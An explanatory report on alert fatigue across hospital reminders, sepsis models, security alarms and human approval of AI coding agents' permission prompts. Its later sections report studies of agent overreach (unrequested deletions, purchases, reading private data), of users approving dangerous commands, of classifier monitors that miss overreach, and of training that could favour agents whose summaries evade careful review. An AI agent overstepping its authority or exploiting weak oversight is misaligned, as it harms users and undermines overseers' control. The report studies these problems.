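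If an extra reminder really caused the 30% drop in the acceptance rate, adding one could reduce the total number of reminders clinicians accept. The median clinician received 3.2 reminders per visit. At an acceptance rate of 20%, that clinician would accept 0.64 reminders per visit. With one more reminder and a 30% lower rate of 14%, the number would fall to 0.59.

However, the study compared different clinicians rather than the same clinicians before and after a change. Those who received more reminders may have had patients for whom the reminders were less suitable, and the adjustment for other illnesses would only partly correct for this. Clinicians who received more drug warnings per visit accepted more reminders, which doesn't fit the overload explanation and is possibly due to an unmeasured difference between their patients.

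The number of patients or visits a clinician had in a year made no difference to acceptance. This is weak evidence against an effect of workload, because a clinician who works two busy days a week can have the same yearly total as one who works four quiet days. The researchers did not measure time pressure or interruptions.

Researchers tested for desensitisation by following six new reminders for at least six months each. Responses peaked early and then fell for only one, a reminder about flu vaccination for patients over 65. Responses to it probably fell because more patients had already been vaccinated elsewhere as the season went on.

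This test could easily have missed desensitisation. The clinians already received more than 4,000 reminders a year, so they may have grown used to pop-ups long before the new ones appeared. Ancker and colleagues acknowledge that this heavy exposure could have hidden an effect. They also cite an earlier study in which doctors' responses to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks, though those responses started much higher and had more room to fall.

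A clinician's first decision strongly predicted later ones. When clinicians overrode a reminder the first time, they overrode 88% of its repeats for the same patient, compared with 52% when they had first accepted it. This could be habit, but a clinician's good reason for dismissing a reminder the first time may still have applied when it reappeared.

### An AI model that warns of sepsis

Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection that doctors need to treat early. In 2018 Epic, a US maker of medical record software, released a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. An outside evaluation in 2021 covered 38,455 hospital stays. According to *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*, the model's sensitivity was 33%, its false-alarm rate was 17% and its precision was 12%. By these figures, it flagged about 18% of all patients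 and missed two thirds of those with sepsis.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient encounters in four US health systems. With thresholds set so that each version caught 60% of sepsis cases, precision was 13% to 26% for the new version and 7% to 14% for the old one.

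Those figures count each patient once, but the model produces a new score every 15 minutes. Wong and colleagues also counted every score above the threshold as an alert, and called it true only if sepsis began within 12 hours. On that count, staff would handle 21 to 35 alerts for each true one, a precision of about 3% to 5%. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports a similar gap, with a precision of 14.5% per hospital stay and about 4% per prediction. A hospital could truthfully report either figure, but the lower one is closer to what a nurse sees when the same patient triggers a new alert every few hours.

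An accurate alert is also of little use if it comes too late. The first version of the model used antibiotics as an input. A doctor who has just ordered antibiotics for suspected sepsis learns little from a sepsis alert and can reasonably dismiss it. When the second version correctly flagged a patient, it typically did so 1.4 to 7.1 hours before clinicians first ordered antibiotics or relevant tests, depending on the health system.

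Wong and colleagues measured the alerts but not what clinicians did about them. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a 2026 commentary, reports that staff at one major health system acknowledged only 13% of the Epic model's alerts in 2023. It attributes this to alert fatigue and workload as much as to the model. This figure doesn't show how many patients a nurse or doctor checked without acknowledging the alert.

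Clinicians responded far more often to two other AI sepsis systems, TREWS and COMPOSER. TREWS, developed at Johns Hopkins, produced 31,591 alerts at five hospitals. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports that clinicians entered an evaluation for 89% of them, and for 73% within three hours. With COMPOSER, nurses closed only about 6% of alerts without acknowledging them, according to *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*.

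Better precision and fewer alerts may be part of the reason. Clinicians confirmed sepsis in 38% of the TREWS alerts they evaluated, and COMPOSER produced fewer than two alerts per nurse per month. But the hospitals also differed in how they introduced the systems and supported staff, and nurses and intensive care doctors gave input throughout the development of TREWS. The 38% also partly measures clinicians' agreement with the system, because they decided which alerts were right.

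The COMPOSER records show no drop in response over five months, but a nurse would have received only about eight alerts in that time, so they are a poor test of whether people tire of alerts. More than half of the acknowledgements were "Will Notify MD Immediately", which records the nurse's intention but doesn't confirm that the nurse notified the doctor.

Some evidence suggests that responding quickly to TREWS alerts matters. The adjusted death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower among patients whose alerts clinicians confirmed within three hours. Response times were not randomised, though, and clinicians may have been quickest to confirm the cases that were easiest to recognise and treat.

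Recent studies have mostly not measured how often staff respond to alerts. *Implementation of an AI-Based Clinical Decision Support System Predicting In-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, a 2026 study of Korean hospitals, found slightly faster treatment after flagged patients' first alerts, but the difference could have been due to chance. The study did not measure whether staff acknowledged or followed the alerts, so it could not determine whether the system had prompted the treatment. Two other 2026 studies collected opinions. Hospital clinicians in *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* rarely found sepsis pop-ups accurate or informative, and many of the junior doctors in *Evaluation of sepsis CDS tool knowledge and utilization among graduate medical trainees* found sepsis alerts disruptive and unhelpful. These opinions do not establish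 response rates, because people who complain about an alert may still act on it.

### Security alerts that are correct but harmless

Security analysts also dismiss most of their alerts. For *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 security staff and interviewed 21 at seven security operations centres. The title comes from an analyst who estimated that 99% of the centre's alarms were false positives and added that "we still have to look at them".

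When the researchers asked what "false positive" meant, they learnt that most of these alarms were what analysts called benign triggers. A benign trigger is a correct detection of something the organisation has a legitimate reason to allow, such as an outdated version of Java on a computer it cannot yet upgrade.

Other alarms came from crude detection rules. One customer sold a product called a "drop table", which an analyst took to be a folding side table. "Drop table" is also a command that deletes part of a database, so every sale set off a database-attack alarm. The analysts could not switch the rule off because it might also catch a real attack. Anyone reading the log would see analysts repeatedly dismissing attack warnings, although they were right to dismiss them.

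The researchers recruited a small sample through managers, and most of the centres were in Europe. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, by Yang, Chen and colleagues, provides numbers from the alert records of a US supercomputing centre. It is the source of the 0.01% figure that Ndichu and colleagues cite for the share of alerts linked to true attacks. The table covers December 2020 to July 2022.

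| Cause | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attack | 1,114 | 0.01% |
| Failed attack | 3.9 million | 27% |
| Benign trigger | 7.1 million | 49% |
| Unknown | 3.4 million | 24% |

The 0.01% figure depends heavily on a single attack, which produced 1,101 of the 1,114 true alerts because the intruder used the captured computer to probe hundreds of others. Without that attack, the share would have been about one in a million. Some of the unknown alerts may also have come from attacks that nobody discovered.

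The 0.01% figure describes the whole stream of alerts before any sorting, so it is not the precision of the alerts that analysts read. Equipment at the centre blocked the failed attacks automatically, and much of the rest was routine information, such as failures in the logging system.

The centre had nine security staff and received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. *SherAgent* (2026) reports that analysts need 10 to 20 minutes to investigate one high-severity alert. At 10 minutes each, nine people working eight hours could investigate 432 alerts a day, less than 2% of the lowest daily total.

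Analysts can still find a true alert among many false ones. On the day that someone misused an internal account to mine cryptocurrency, one alert out of 24,921 concerned the mining, and the centre detected it from that alert. Staff had written the rule behind the alert after an earlier mining incident for which the network monitor had raised no alert. An alert of a rare and specific type can evidently stand out even when almost all alerts are false. However, the network monitor raised no alert for four of the 11 successful attacks between 2018 and 2022, which users or other sources reported instead.

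Analysts cope with this volume in ways that an override log may not show. Ndichu and colleagues describe analysts who write blanket rules to suppress alerts, skim the queue by severity, or rely too heavily on the software's severity scores. One suppression rule can dismiss thousands of future alerts without any being logged as overrides.

When analysts do record a reason for dismissing an alert, it may not explain their decision. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) showed 12 staff at a working security operations centre real alarms from that centre. The staff correctly judged whether an alarm was a real security problem in 83% of cases, but they rarely justified their judgement correctly. They may have relied on experience that they could not put into words, or guessed that an alarm was harmless because most are. Only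 experience would help them with an unusual true alarm.

### How to measure an override culture

The most direct test for an override culture is to have experts judge a random sample of a team's flags without knowing how the team responded, then compare how often the team dismissed true flags and false ones. A team that dismisses 95% of false flags is sorting them well if it dismisses only 10% of true ones, but hardly sorting them at all if it dismisses 85%.

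Such reviews are expensive, and true flags may be too rare to give a reliable figure. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* advises managers to monitor several measures, including response times and reasons for overrides, instead of a single override rate. The table lists measures that could reveal an override culture, along with other possible explanations for each result.

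| Measure | Possible sign of an override culture | Other explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Override rates of teams or reviewers who see similar flags | Large, lasting differences | Their cases differ in ways the records don't show |
| Stock reasons for dismissal | One reason dominates, and the promised follow-up rarely happens | The reason is usually true |
| Time to dismissal | Too short to read the flag | The reviewer recognises a repeat |
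| Cost of stopping work | The reviewer loses time, while others bear the cost of a miss | The flags are not worth anyone's time |
| Results of escalating a flag | Mistakes bring blame, while correct escalations bring no reply | Many escalations are careless |

Ancker and colleagues found that nurse practitioners were more than four times as likely as physicians in the same clinics to accept a drug warning, after adjustment for how ill their patients were. The true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 12, and both groups rarely accepted the warnings (0.9% for nurse practitioners and 0.2% for physicians). The two professions accepted reminders at similar rates, so nurse practitioners were not simply more willing to accept alerts of any kind. The researchers suggest that nurse practitioners may follow guidelines more closely, or may defer to drug warnings because they have less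 training in pharmacology. Differences in override rates can therefore reflect knowledge as well as shared habits.

Stock reasons for dismissing an alert are most useful when someone can check them. If a doctor dismisses the blood pressure alert with "will repeat the blood pressure measurement", the patient's record should soon contain a second reading, and a manager could count how often it does. Several of the drug studies recorded "other" with no explanation, which a manager can't check.

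Clinicians may dismiss a warning quickly because it appears at a bad time. One clinician in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* explained that people open a patient's chart with a specific goal, so a prompt to update the patient's resuscitation status is not a priority at that moment. To distinguish this from a general habit of clicking warnings away, a hospital could measure dismissal times only for warnings that the clinician has never seen before and that concern the current task.

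Incentives can push reviewers either to dismiss alarms or to pass them on. Some security centres judge analysts by how many cases they close, which rewards quick dismissal. In contrast, analysts who monitor other companies' networks told Alahmadi and colleagues that they passed a great many alarms on to the customer because they feared fines or looking incompetent if they missed something. Such a team would have a low override rate, but the customer's staff would have to do most of the sorting, and most of the alarms they received would be harmless.

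In 2013, attackers stole customers' card data from Target, a US retailer, although new detection software had spotted their malware. Target's security team in Bangalore passed the alarm to the team in Minneapolis, which took no action. Alahmadi and colleagues suggest that the Minneapolis team may have doubted the alarm. Target's staff had also disabled a feature that could have deleted the malware automatically. Many security centres avoid such automatic responses because a false alarm could interrupt the business, so stopping an attack depends on staff believing the alarm.

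## Tests of people approving the actions of AI agents

When an AI agent asks for permission, it waits until someone answers, so ignoring the prompt is safe. Harm follows only if the user approves something they should have refused. Target, by contrast, lost its customers' data because nobody acted on an alarm.

### How a permission prompt works

Most of the evidence concerns coding agents, which write and test software on a user's own computer. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes the cycle they follow. A language model requests an action, such as editing a file or running a command. A surrounding program, called a harness, either performs the action at once or asks the user first, then returns the result to the model, which chooses the next step. A single session can repeat this cycle hundreds of times.

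In manual mode, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, can read files without asking but needs approval to edit a file or run a command, according to Anthropic's documentation. The user can approve the action once or tell the agent not to ask again. Anthropic says the second choice lasts until the session ends for file edits, but for commands it usually saves a rule that also applies to future sessions on the same project. A user who makes that choice in a hurry can therefore approve actions they have not yet seen.

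An alarm sounds when a detector picks up a sign of trouble, but many permission prompts appear only because an action is of a type that needs approval, so they are hardly evidence that anything is wrong. Refusing also immediately delays the work the agent is doing for the user. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, points out that agents are designed to look for another route after a refusal, so saying no may just lead to another prompt.

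Even a user who reads every word of an approval prompt may not have enough information to make the right decision. Wang, Li and Tian (2026) observe in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* that most prompts in working products show a raw command on a single line. The command to build a program, for example, can look the same whether or not it will change files elsewhere on the computer.

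The threshold reasoning described earlier applies here too. Suppose that reading a command properly takes 10 seconds, and that the damage from approving a dangerous one would take the user ten hours to repair. If reading always reveals the danger, it saves time on average when more than one prompt in 3,600 is dangerous. If reading reveals the danger in only one dangerous prompt in ten, the threshold is one in 360. A user who approves prompts without reading them could be careless or could be acting reasonably, depending on how rare dangerous prompts are and how often reading would reveal the danger.

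### What a 97% approval rate means

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's earlier article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the figure at 93%. Anthropic accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but sees the high rate as a sign that many users approve by reflex.

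Like an override rate, an approval rate can't show on its own whether users are paying attention. If 5 prompts in 1,000 are dangerous, a user who approves 97% has refused 30, which could include all five dangerous ones or none. We would also need to know which prompts deserved a refusal, and Anthropic's usage figures don't include that.

People also disagree about how risky an agent's actions are. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026), reviewers judged the risk of 125 agent actions. Their agreement was only moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Two careful users could therefore approve rather different shares of the same prompts.

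Anthropic contrasts the 97% with users' responses to the plans Claude Code presents for a task, which they reject 39% of the time. This shows that users do not approve everything the agent proposes. But a user may reject a safe plan because they want the work done differently, so we would expect users to reject plans more often than commands even if they read both with equal care. A plan also describes a whole approach to the task, whereas a command is one small step whose purpose may be unclear.

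Many users have arranged to see fewer permission prompts. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written at least one rule that allows certain commands without asking. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any command and another 43% have rules that are nearly as broad. It is unclear whether these are percentages of all active users or only of those who had written a rule, so the proportion with very broad rules could be about a quarter or about half. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off.

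A narrow rule can be sensible, like adjusting a hospital monitor that keeps sounding for a harmless condition. A broad rule is more like what the nurses did when they switched off blood pressure monitoring, because it also silences warnings the user would have wanted. Neither kind of rule shows why the user wrote it. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or the need to keep work moving rather than from growing trust.

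Users who stop approving individual steps may still be supervising the agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it about 750 times did so in more than 40%. But the experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between the user's messages), compared with 5% for new users. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Passi, 2026) describes developers who set limits in advance, planned the work jointly with the agent, watched it as it worked or reviewed the results afterwards.

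These habits could catch many mistakes that a prompt would not. However, people most often interrupted to supply missing context or a correction, and some interrupted because the agent was slow, so a higher rate of interruption is only weak evidence of attention to safety. Reviewing the work afterwards does not help if the damage is permanent. Zhong and colleagues studied public reports of coding agents misusing files, and in 40% of the cases where they could tell how much was recovered, the user could not fully recover what was lost.

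### One dangerous command among the routine ones

Measuring attention directly requires showing people a request they should refuse. Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid testers, hired through a research vendor for what they thought was a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, and nothing dangerous ran if they did.

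Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. Anthropic gave the same commands to its automatic classifier, a separate AI model that decides whether to block an action, and it blocked 937 of them (89%). The table's two figures for cases where tester and classifier agreed are calculated from the totals Anthropic reports.

| | Classifier blocked the command | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
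| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

With this many testers, chance could have shifted the refusal rate by only about two percentage points either way. In a trial on 10,000 real actions by agents working for Anthropic's staff, an earlier version of the classifier blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. If the later version behaved the same way, it was not simply blocking everything.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. This decline looks like fatigue, but it accounts for only about 4% of the misses, because testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session. If the refusal rate had stayed at 17% throughout, testers would have caught about 179 commands instead of 143 and missed about 874 instead of 910.

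Testers may have arrived with habits from years of clicking through dialogue boxes, so the test doesn't rule out habituation over a longer period. But tiredness within the session is a poor explanation for most of the failure, because on these figures a rest break that fully restored a tester's attention would bring the refusal rate back only to about 17%.

Even the decline is uncertain, because Anthropic does not say whether it randomised when the dangerous prompt appeared. If it did not, the people who saw that prompt late may have differed from those who saw it early. For example, someone who approves everything immediately will get through more prompts in an hour than someone who reads them. The group that had already seen more than 50 prompts could then include a larger share of people who never read them, and the refusal rate would fall even if nobody's attention had changed.

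Anthropic also doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless prompts, so we can't tell whether their refusals were deliberate. Users in ordinary work refuse about 3% of all prompts. The testers' 5% refusal rate late in a session is barely higher, so by then they may hardly have distinguished dangerous commands from safe ones. The comparison is rough because the testers and ordinary users are different people doing different work.

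The artificial workspace probably made testers less careful. They had no files of their own to lose and may have assumed that the environment was disposable, which would have made approving a destructive command harmless to them. Refusing it might have delayed the coding job they thought they were there to do. But they knew that someone was evaluating them, which usually makes people more careful. Anthropic also describes the command as clearly dangerous, and a more ambiguous one might have been harder to catch.

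The testers' expertise is also uncertain. They are described as "paid professional testers" in Anthropic's text, but as "paid developers" in a chart caption reproduced by Willison (2026) in the blog post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. A tester who rarely uses a command line might not recognise a destructive command even after reading it closely.

Anthropic had a strong interest in the result. It published the test in the article announcing that the classifier would replace manual prompts as the default for most individual and team subscribers. A poor score for people and a good score for the classifier both support that decision. Anthropic also reported in the article that teams using the classifier get more work done. The article only summarises the method, so outsiders cannot check the commands or the instructions to testers. Willison accepts that constant approval requests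 don't produce safe behaviour, but he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about resisting attacks.

In Anthropic's earlier trial, the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, and Anthropic warned that it was no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes systems. The controlled test does not contradict that warning, because it measured what people did in a routine session, not what they can do when they try hard. Like the controlled test, Anthropic's comparison of real sessions under manual and automatic approval favoured the classifier, but it did not assign users to either mode at random.

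### People supervising an assistant through a simulated day

People did much better in an experiment unrelated to coding. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 US residents who did not work in the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and errands. The assistant proposed 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for its assigned tasks and 7 went beyond them, which the study counted as overreach. Yan registered the outcomes and the analysis before collecting the main data, which makes it harder to pick a favourable result afterwards.

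One group of 34 people approved or refused every action. A second group of 44 saw only the ten actions that an AI model had picked out for review, including all seven that overreached. The third group, of 35 people, first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information. Everyone saw the same plain descriptions of the actions, including any amount of money or recipient.

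The table shows how often each group approved the overreaching actions in the prompts they saw.

| Action nobody had asked for | Approved every action | Saw prompts chosen by a model | Wrote their own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add travel insurance for $12 | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
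| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| Buy an airport lounge pass for $25 | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| All seven | 40% | 46% | 67% |

People who decided on every action approved 96 of the 238 overreaching requests, or 40%. They also approved 94% of the necessary actions, so they were clearly telling the two apart. The 40% may overstate their mistakes, because Yan counted an action as overreach if the task had not called for it, and a user is entitled to accept a helpful suggestion. Most people would probably be happy for an assistant to confirm a flight, for example, and without that action the figure falls to 32%.

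The group that wrote rules did worst, although the rules were meant to give people firmer control. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision until the assistant was about to act. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group, people had personally approved 133. After adjustment, the group's rate of blocking overreach was about 20 percentage points lower than that of the group that decided on everything. Participants in all three groups said they felt highly in control.

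Yan could not determine why the people who wrote rules approved more. These people saw only the actions that their own rules sent back to them. For example, those who chose "never" for private information did not appear in the figures for reading messages. Yan also recruited some of the rule writers later than the others, although the result was similar without the late recruits.

The first group saw 18 prompts, of which 7 (39%) deserved a refusal by Yan's standard. The second saw 10, of which 7 (70%) did. If a larger share of true flags made people more alert, as the cry-wolf effect predicts, the second group should have refused more of the overreach, but it refused slightly less. A test with groups of this size could have missed a modest benefit, and 18 prompts in a session of about 11 minutes are too few to tire anyone.

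### A browser game about approving commands

Wauters (2026), in *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, analysed more than 40,000 plays and 409,000 decisions from a public browser game in which players approve or deny a coding agent's commands under time pressure. About 34% of the commands were threats, and the average player missed a third of them.

Players missed only 12% of the most obviously destructive commands but 35% of the commands to access private files outside the agent's task. The command they missed most often, 65% of the time, looked routine. The log just above the prompt showed what it would really do, but most players evidently did not read the log or did not understand it. In real work, checking a command often means looking through more material than this log.

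Many players caught threats by blocking a large share of all commands. About 35% caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands. Players blocked one routine command for clearing out old files 45% of the time. A developer who blocked this many safe commands at work would soon find the agent useless, so the game's catch rate is probably higher than anyone could sustain in a real job.

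Misses became less common over the first few commands and more common again towards the end of a play, whatever its length. Wauters suggests that the rise may reflect fatigue or the stress of running out of time. The players had chosen to try a game about AI security, and the same person could play many times.

### Why the results differ so much

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller experiment in which 80 unpaid volunteers each decided whether to approve 12 requests from an AI agent. Half the requests broke a restriction that the user had set at the start, often in a way that depended on what the agent had done several steps earlier. One group saw a conventional prompt with a short description of the action. Another saw the user's original restriction, the relevant history and a statement of the actions' combined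 effect.

The table compares the groups in which people answered prompts without a model or a standing rule to filter them.

| Test | Main job | Share of prompts that were bad | Bad requests approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, paid testers | Coding | One prompt per session | 86% |
| Hossain and colleagues, conventional prompt | Judging requests | 50% | 55% |
| Yan, approval of every action | Judging requests | 39% | 40% |
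| Wauters, browser game | Judging requests | About 34% | About 33% |
| Hossain and colleagues, fullest display | Judging requests | 50% | 24% |

An obvious possible explanation for the gap between Anthropic's testers and everyone else is prevalence, the share of prompts that are bad. In Fleck and Mitroff's tool-search experiment, described earlier, the odds of a miss rose about fourfold when the share of images with a tool fell from a half to one in fifty. The same rise in the odds would increase the game's miss rate from one in three to about two in three. The comparison is crude because the tasks are very different, but it suggests that rarity could explain a good part of the gap, but not all of it.

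Rarity cannot explain the differences among the other tests. Volunteers with the conventional prompt approved more bad requests than the game's players did, although bad requests were more common in the volunteers' experiment. The conventional prompt often omitted the facts that made the request unacceptable, so even a perfectly attentive person would have had to guess. With the fullest display, unsafe approvals fell from 55% to 24%, while approvals of legitimate requests fell only from 92% to 86%. The typical decision took about 33 seconds instead of 16, which would add nearly half an hour a day for a user with a hundred daily prompts.

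Expectation differs from prevalence because people can watch for bad requests before they have seen any. Players of the game knew that some commands were threats, and participants in the other two experiments knew that their job was to allow or refuse what an assistant proposed. Anthropic's testers believed they were taking part in a coding study, so they had little reason to expect a dangerous command and no reason to think they were supposed to catch one.

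The testers also had coding to do. In control-room experiments by Manzey and colleagues, students given a third task stopped checking alarms that were unlikely to be true, though they had checked them when less busy. A tester who approves a prompt without reading it gets back to coding sooner, whereas a participant whose only job is to judge requests gains little by hurrying, apart from finishing early.

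Nobody in any of these tests could lose real files or money, but the low stakes probably matter less than they seem to. Yan's participants had as little to lose as Anthropic's testers, yet they refused 60% of the overreaching actions. They may have cared more because it is easier to imagine a bank account or a private message as one's own than a test project on somebody else's computer.

The tests differ in all these respects at once, so we can't tell how much each contributes to the gap. An experiment could separate them by giving everyone the same coding job and varying only how many dangerous prompts appear, or only whether the instructions mention them. Until someone runs it, the 13.6% is best read as an estimate for people who are busy, unwarned and working on something that isn't theirs. Developers at work are also busy and unwarned, and may see dangerous prompts even less often, but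 they know their own project and would suffer if it were destroyed.

### Whether agents wear down the people who oversee them

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the way companies build agents makes people worse at overseeing them. Users have to supervise the agent while pursuing their own goal. The agent produces plans, commands and explanations faster than anyone can review them and keeps asking for approval, so users stop paying close attention. Over time, they also practise the underlying work less and lose the skill needed to spot mistakes. The point about lost skill extends what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983, that the more a system does by itself, the less prepared its operator is to take over when it fails.

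Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop, which could arise without any developer intending it. Developers may treat a user's approval as a sign that the agent did well and use it in training or evaluation. If tired users approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, training could favour agents that produce confident, skimmable summaries. Users would then be even less likely to review carefully, and their approvals would be an even worse guide to quality.

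Anthropic's test gives the argument some support, since refusals fell from 17% to 5% as prompts accumulated. But oversight can only wear down if it worked at first, and most testers failed near the beginning. Yan's participants approved 40% of the overreach in a few minutes. These failures look more like a poor fit between the person and the task from the outset, with too little reason to look or too little information to judge by. Mitchell and colleagues discuss these problems too, and these data support their complaints about the design of prompts better than their claim that overseeing an agent degrades the overseer.

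In the usage data, experienced users approve fewer actions individually, as the argument predicts, but they also interrupt the agent more, which does not suggest that they have given up supervising. They may be focusing their attention on the moments when it is most useful. However, people who found the agent hard to supervise may have stopped using it before their 750th session, leaving more capable supervisors in the experienced group. A fair test would follow the same people for months and give them requests of equal difficulty at the start and the end.

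Skill loss needs that kind of study as well. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on loss of skill after sustained use of AI, developers' own accounts of losing concentration, and brain recordings from people who wrote essays with a language model. None of this research measures whether someone who has used a coding agent for a year is worse at refusing a dangerous command. The feedback loop is also a hypothesis. To test it, researchers would need to compare agents' summaries from before and after training on approvals, and see whether the later ones were harder to check.

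Mitchell and colleagues argue that better tools will not solve the problem, because clearer explanations help but cannot fix fatigue over long sessions or a user's lack of expertise. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, the fullest display more than halved unsafe approvals compared with a conventional prompt, but people who had made at most a dozen decisions still approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests. Much of the gain came from supplying the missing facts. Arranging the same facts around their consequences instead of chronologically lowered unsafe approvals by a further 8 percentage points, but that difference could have been due to chance.

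Mitchell and colleagues also respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise. They also doubt that people can adapt as fast as agents improve. The rise in interruptions among experienced users may be a sign of some adaptation, but it started from a low level and is weak evidence of how users handle dangerous requests in particular.

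Mitchell and colleagues' remedies include regular breaks, rotation between tasks and planted errors, which managers would slip into an agent's output to check whether the overseer notices. They suggest that a missed error could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. Anthropic's test in effect gave each of 1,053 people a single planted error, and most missed it. If most overseers also miss the first one they see, an organisation following this advice could have to give most of them a break, a new task or retraining after a single test.

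## What happens when alerts are made fewer or more precise

If people respond poorly because too many alerts are false or unimportant, removing those alerts should help. Researchers who have tried this have measured how many alerts remained, how well people responded to the true ones, or how much harm followed. One of these can improve without the others improving. For example, switching off all the monitors in a hospital would eliminate their alarms but put patients in more danger.

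### Cutting the number of hospital alarms

Hospitals commonly reduce alarms by widening the monitor's limits or adding a delay before the alarm sounds. *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* uses one unit's records to estimate how many alarms each change would remove.

| Alarm | Change in limit | Removed by new limit | Removed by extra 10-second delay | Removed by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
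| Low blood oxygen | 90% to 88% | 30% | 42% | 55% |
| Low blood pressure | 80 to 75 mmHg | 68% | 11% | 72% |
| Slow heartbeat | 40 to 35 beats a minute | 8% | 55% | 97% |

Widening a limit removes alarms from readings that hover near the old one, and adding a delay removes brief alarms. The estimates of how many alarms would be removed are maximums, because some of these readings might have gone on to cross the new limit. The changes may also be unsafe. The average limits that anaesthetists in a survey considered reasonable were 88% for oxygen, 86 mmHg for blood pressure and 48 beats a minute for heart rate. They accepted the wider oxygen limit but wanted earlier warnings for blood pressure and heart rate than the wider limits would give.

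*Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management* summarises a US study in which adjusting the alarm limits for heart rate and breathing rate by 15% cut non-actionable alarms by 43% without compromising patient safety. The study was not randomised, and serious harm from a missed alarm is rare enough that a small study could easily fail to detect it.

In *Safety Huddle Intervention for Reducing Physiologic Monitor Alarms* (2018), Bonafide, Localio and colleagues focused on the few patients who set off most of the alarms. They paired eight units of a children's hospital and tossed a coin to decide which unit in each pair would discuss alarms at its daily safety meeting. On weekdays, the researchers gave the nurse in charge a sheet listing up to four patients who had set off the largest number of urgent alarms in the previous four hours. Staff could then stop monitoring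 a patient who no longer needed it, widen an alarm limit, lengthen the delay before an alarm sounded, or replace a sensor. Staff agreed on a change in 62% of the 580 discussions and nearly always carried it out.

Patients whose alarms staff discussed had 135 fewer alarms a day afterwards. Other patients with many alarms also had 38 fewer a day, probably because spells of frequent alarms often end on their own, so the discussions may account for a drop of about 97. But the units as a whole had only 2 fewer alarms per patient per day than the comparison units, and the true effect could plausibly range from 7 fewer to 6 more.

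The meetings covered an average of only 0.85 patients per unit per day, too few to reduce a unit's alarms much. Bonafide and colleagues calculate that on a unit with 20 patients and 1,200 alarms a day, the meetings would remove about 61 alarms, or 5%, and new patients with many alarms would keep arriving. They recommend changing the default limits and delays first, then using meetings for the patients who still have many alarms. The emergency team was called 26 times for patients discussed in the meetings, and none of the calls was related to the changes that came out of those meetings. The trial did not measure whether nurses responded better to the remaining alarms.

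Leaving each nurse to adjust the monitors may not work. Ruppel, De Vaux and colleagues (2018) note in *Testing physiologic monitor alarm customization software to reduce alarm rates* that nurses may not adjust them because of competing demands and alarm fatigue itself.

### Responding to the alerts that remain

A simulator experiment seems to be direct evidence that people respond better to fewer alarms. In *Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings*, 30 nurses and nursing assistants looked after three mannequins while alarms sounded for one of them. Half the participants received 18 alarms, 8 of them actionable. The other half received the same 8 actionable alarms but only 3 others. The first group addressed 69% of its alarms, and the second addressed 87%.

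However, these percentages include the unimportant alarms. The first group addressed about 12 of its 18 alarms on average, which could have included all 8 actionable ones, so the second group's higher percentage doesn't prove that it missed fewer true alarms. The rate of mistakes on alarms that participants did address is better evidence. It fell from 9.5% to 2.6%.

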